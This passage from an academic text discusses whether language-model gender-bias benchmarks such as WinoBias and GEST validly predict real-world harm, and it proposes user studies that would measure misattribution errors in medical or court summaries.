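*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to assess how well each supported the claim that its test measures what it is supposed to. It warns that a weak link between a test and what it is meant to measure can lead to unsupported scientific claims and misguided policy, and it provides a checklist for building new benchmarks. Whoever introduces a measure therefore has to provide evidence that it is valid. For a gender-bias score, a correlation with WinoBias is only part of that evidence, because the link between WinoBias and harm also has to be shown.

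The most direct attempt to test the link between benchmark scores and real-world bias is still Lum and colleagues' comparison of short bias tests with stories, personas and English exercises. They conclude in the published version (2025) that there may not yet be evidence to justify standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for real-world bias. Their own tasks are only a step closer to the real world. They acknowledged in the first version that they had not based their prompts on a systematic study of what people type, and a stereotyped bedtime story is only a possible cause of harm.

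In the 2024 version of their paper, Bommasani and Liang recommend user studies that document the harm a particular technology does in a particular setting. For coreference, researchers could take software that summarises medical notes or court records and count how often it attributes a woman's actions to a man, or the reverse. They could then test whether GEST, WinoBias or simple accuracy best predicts which language model makes the fewest such errors. This would be slower and more expensive than computing another correlation, but it would measure mistakes about real people.
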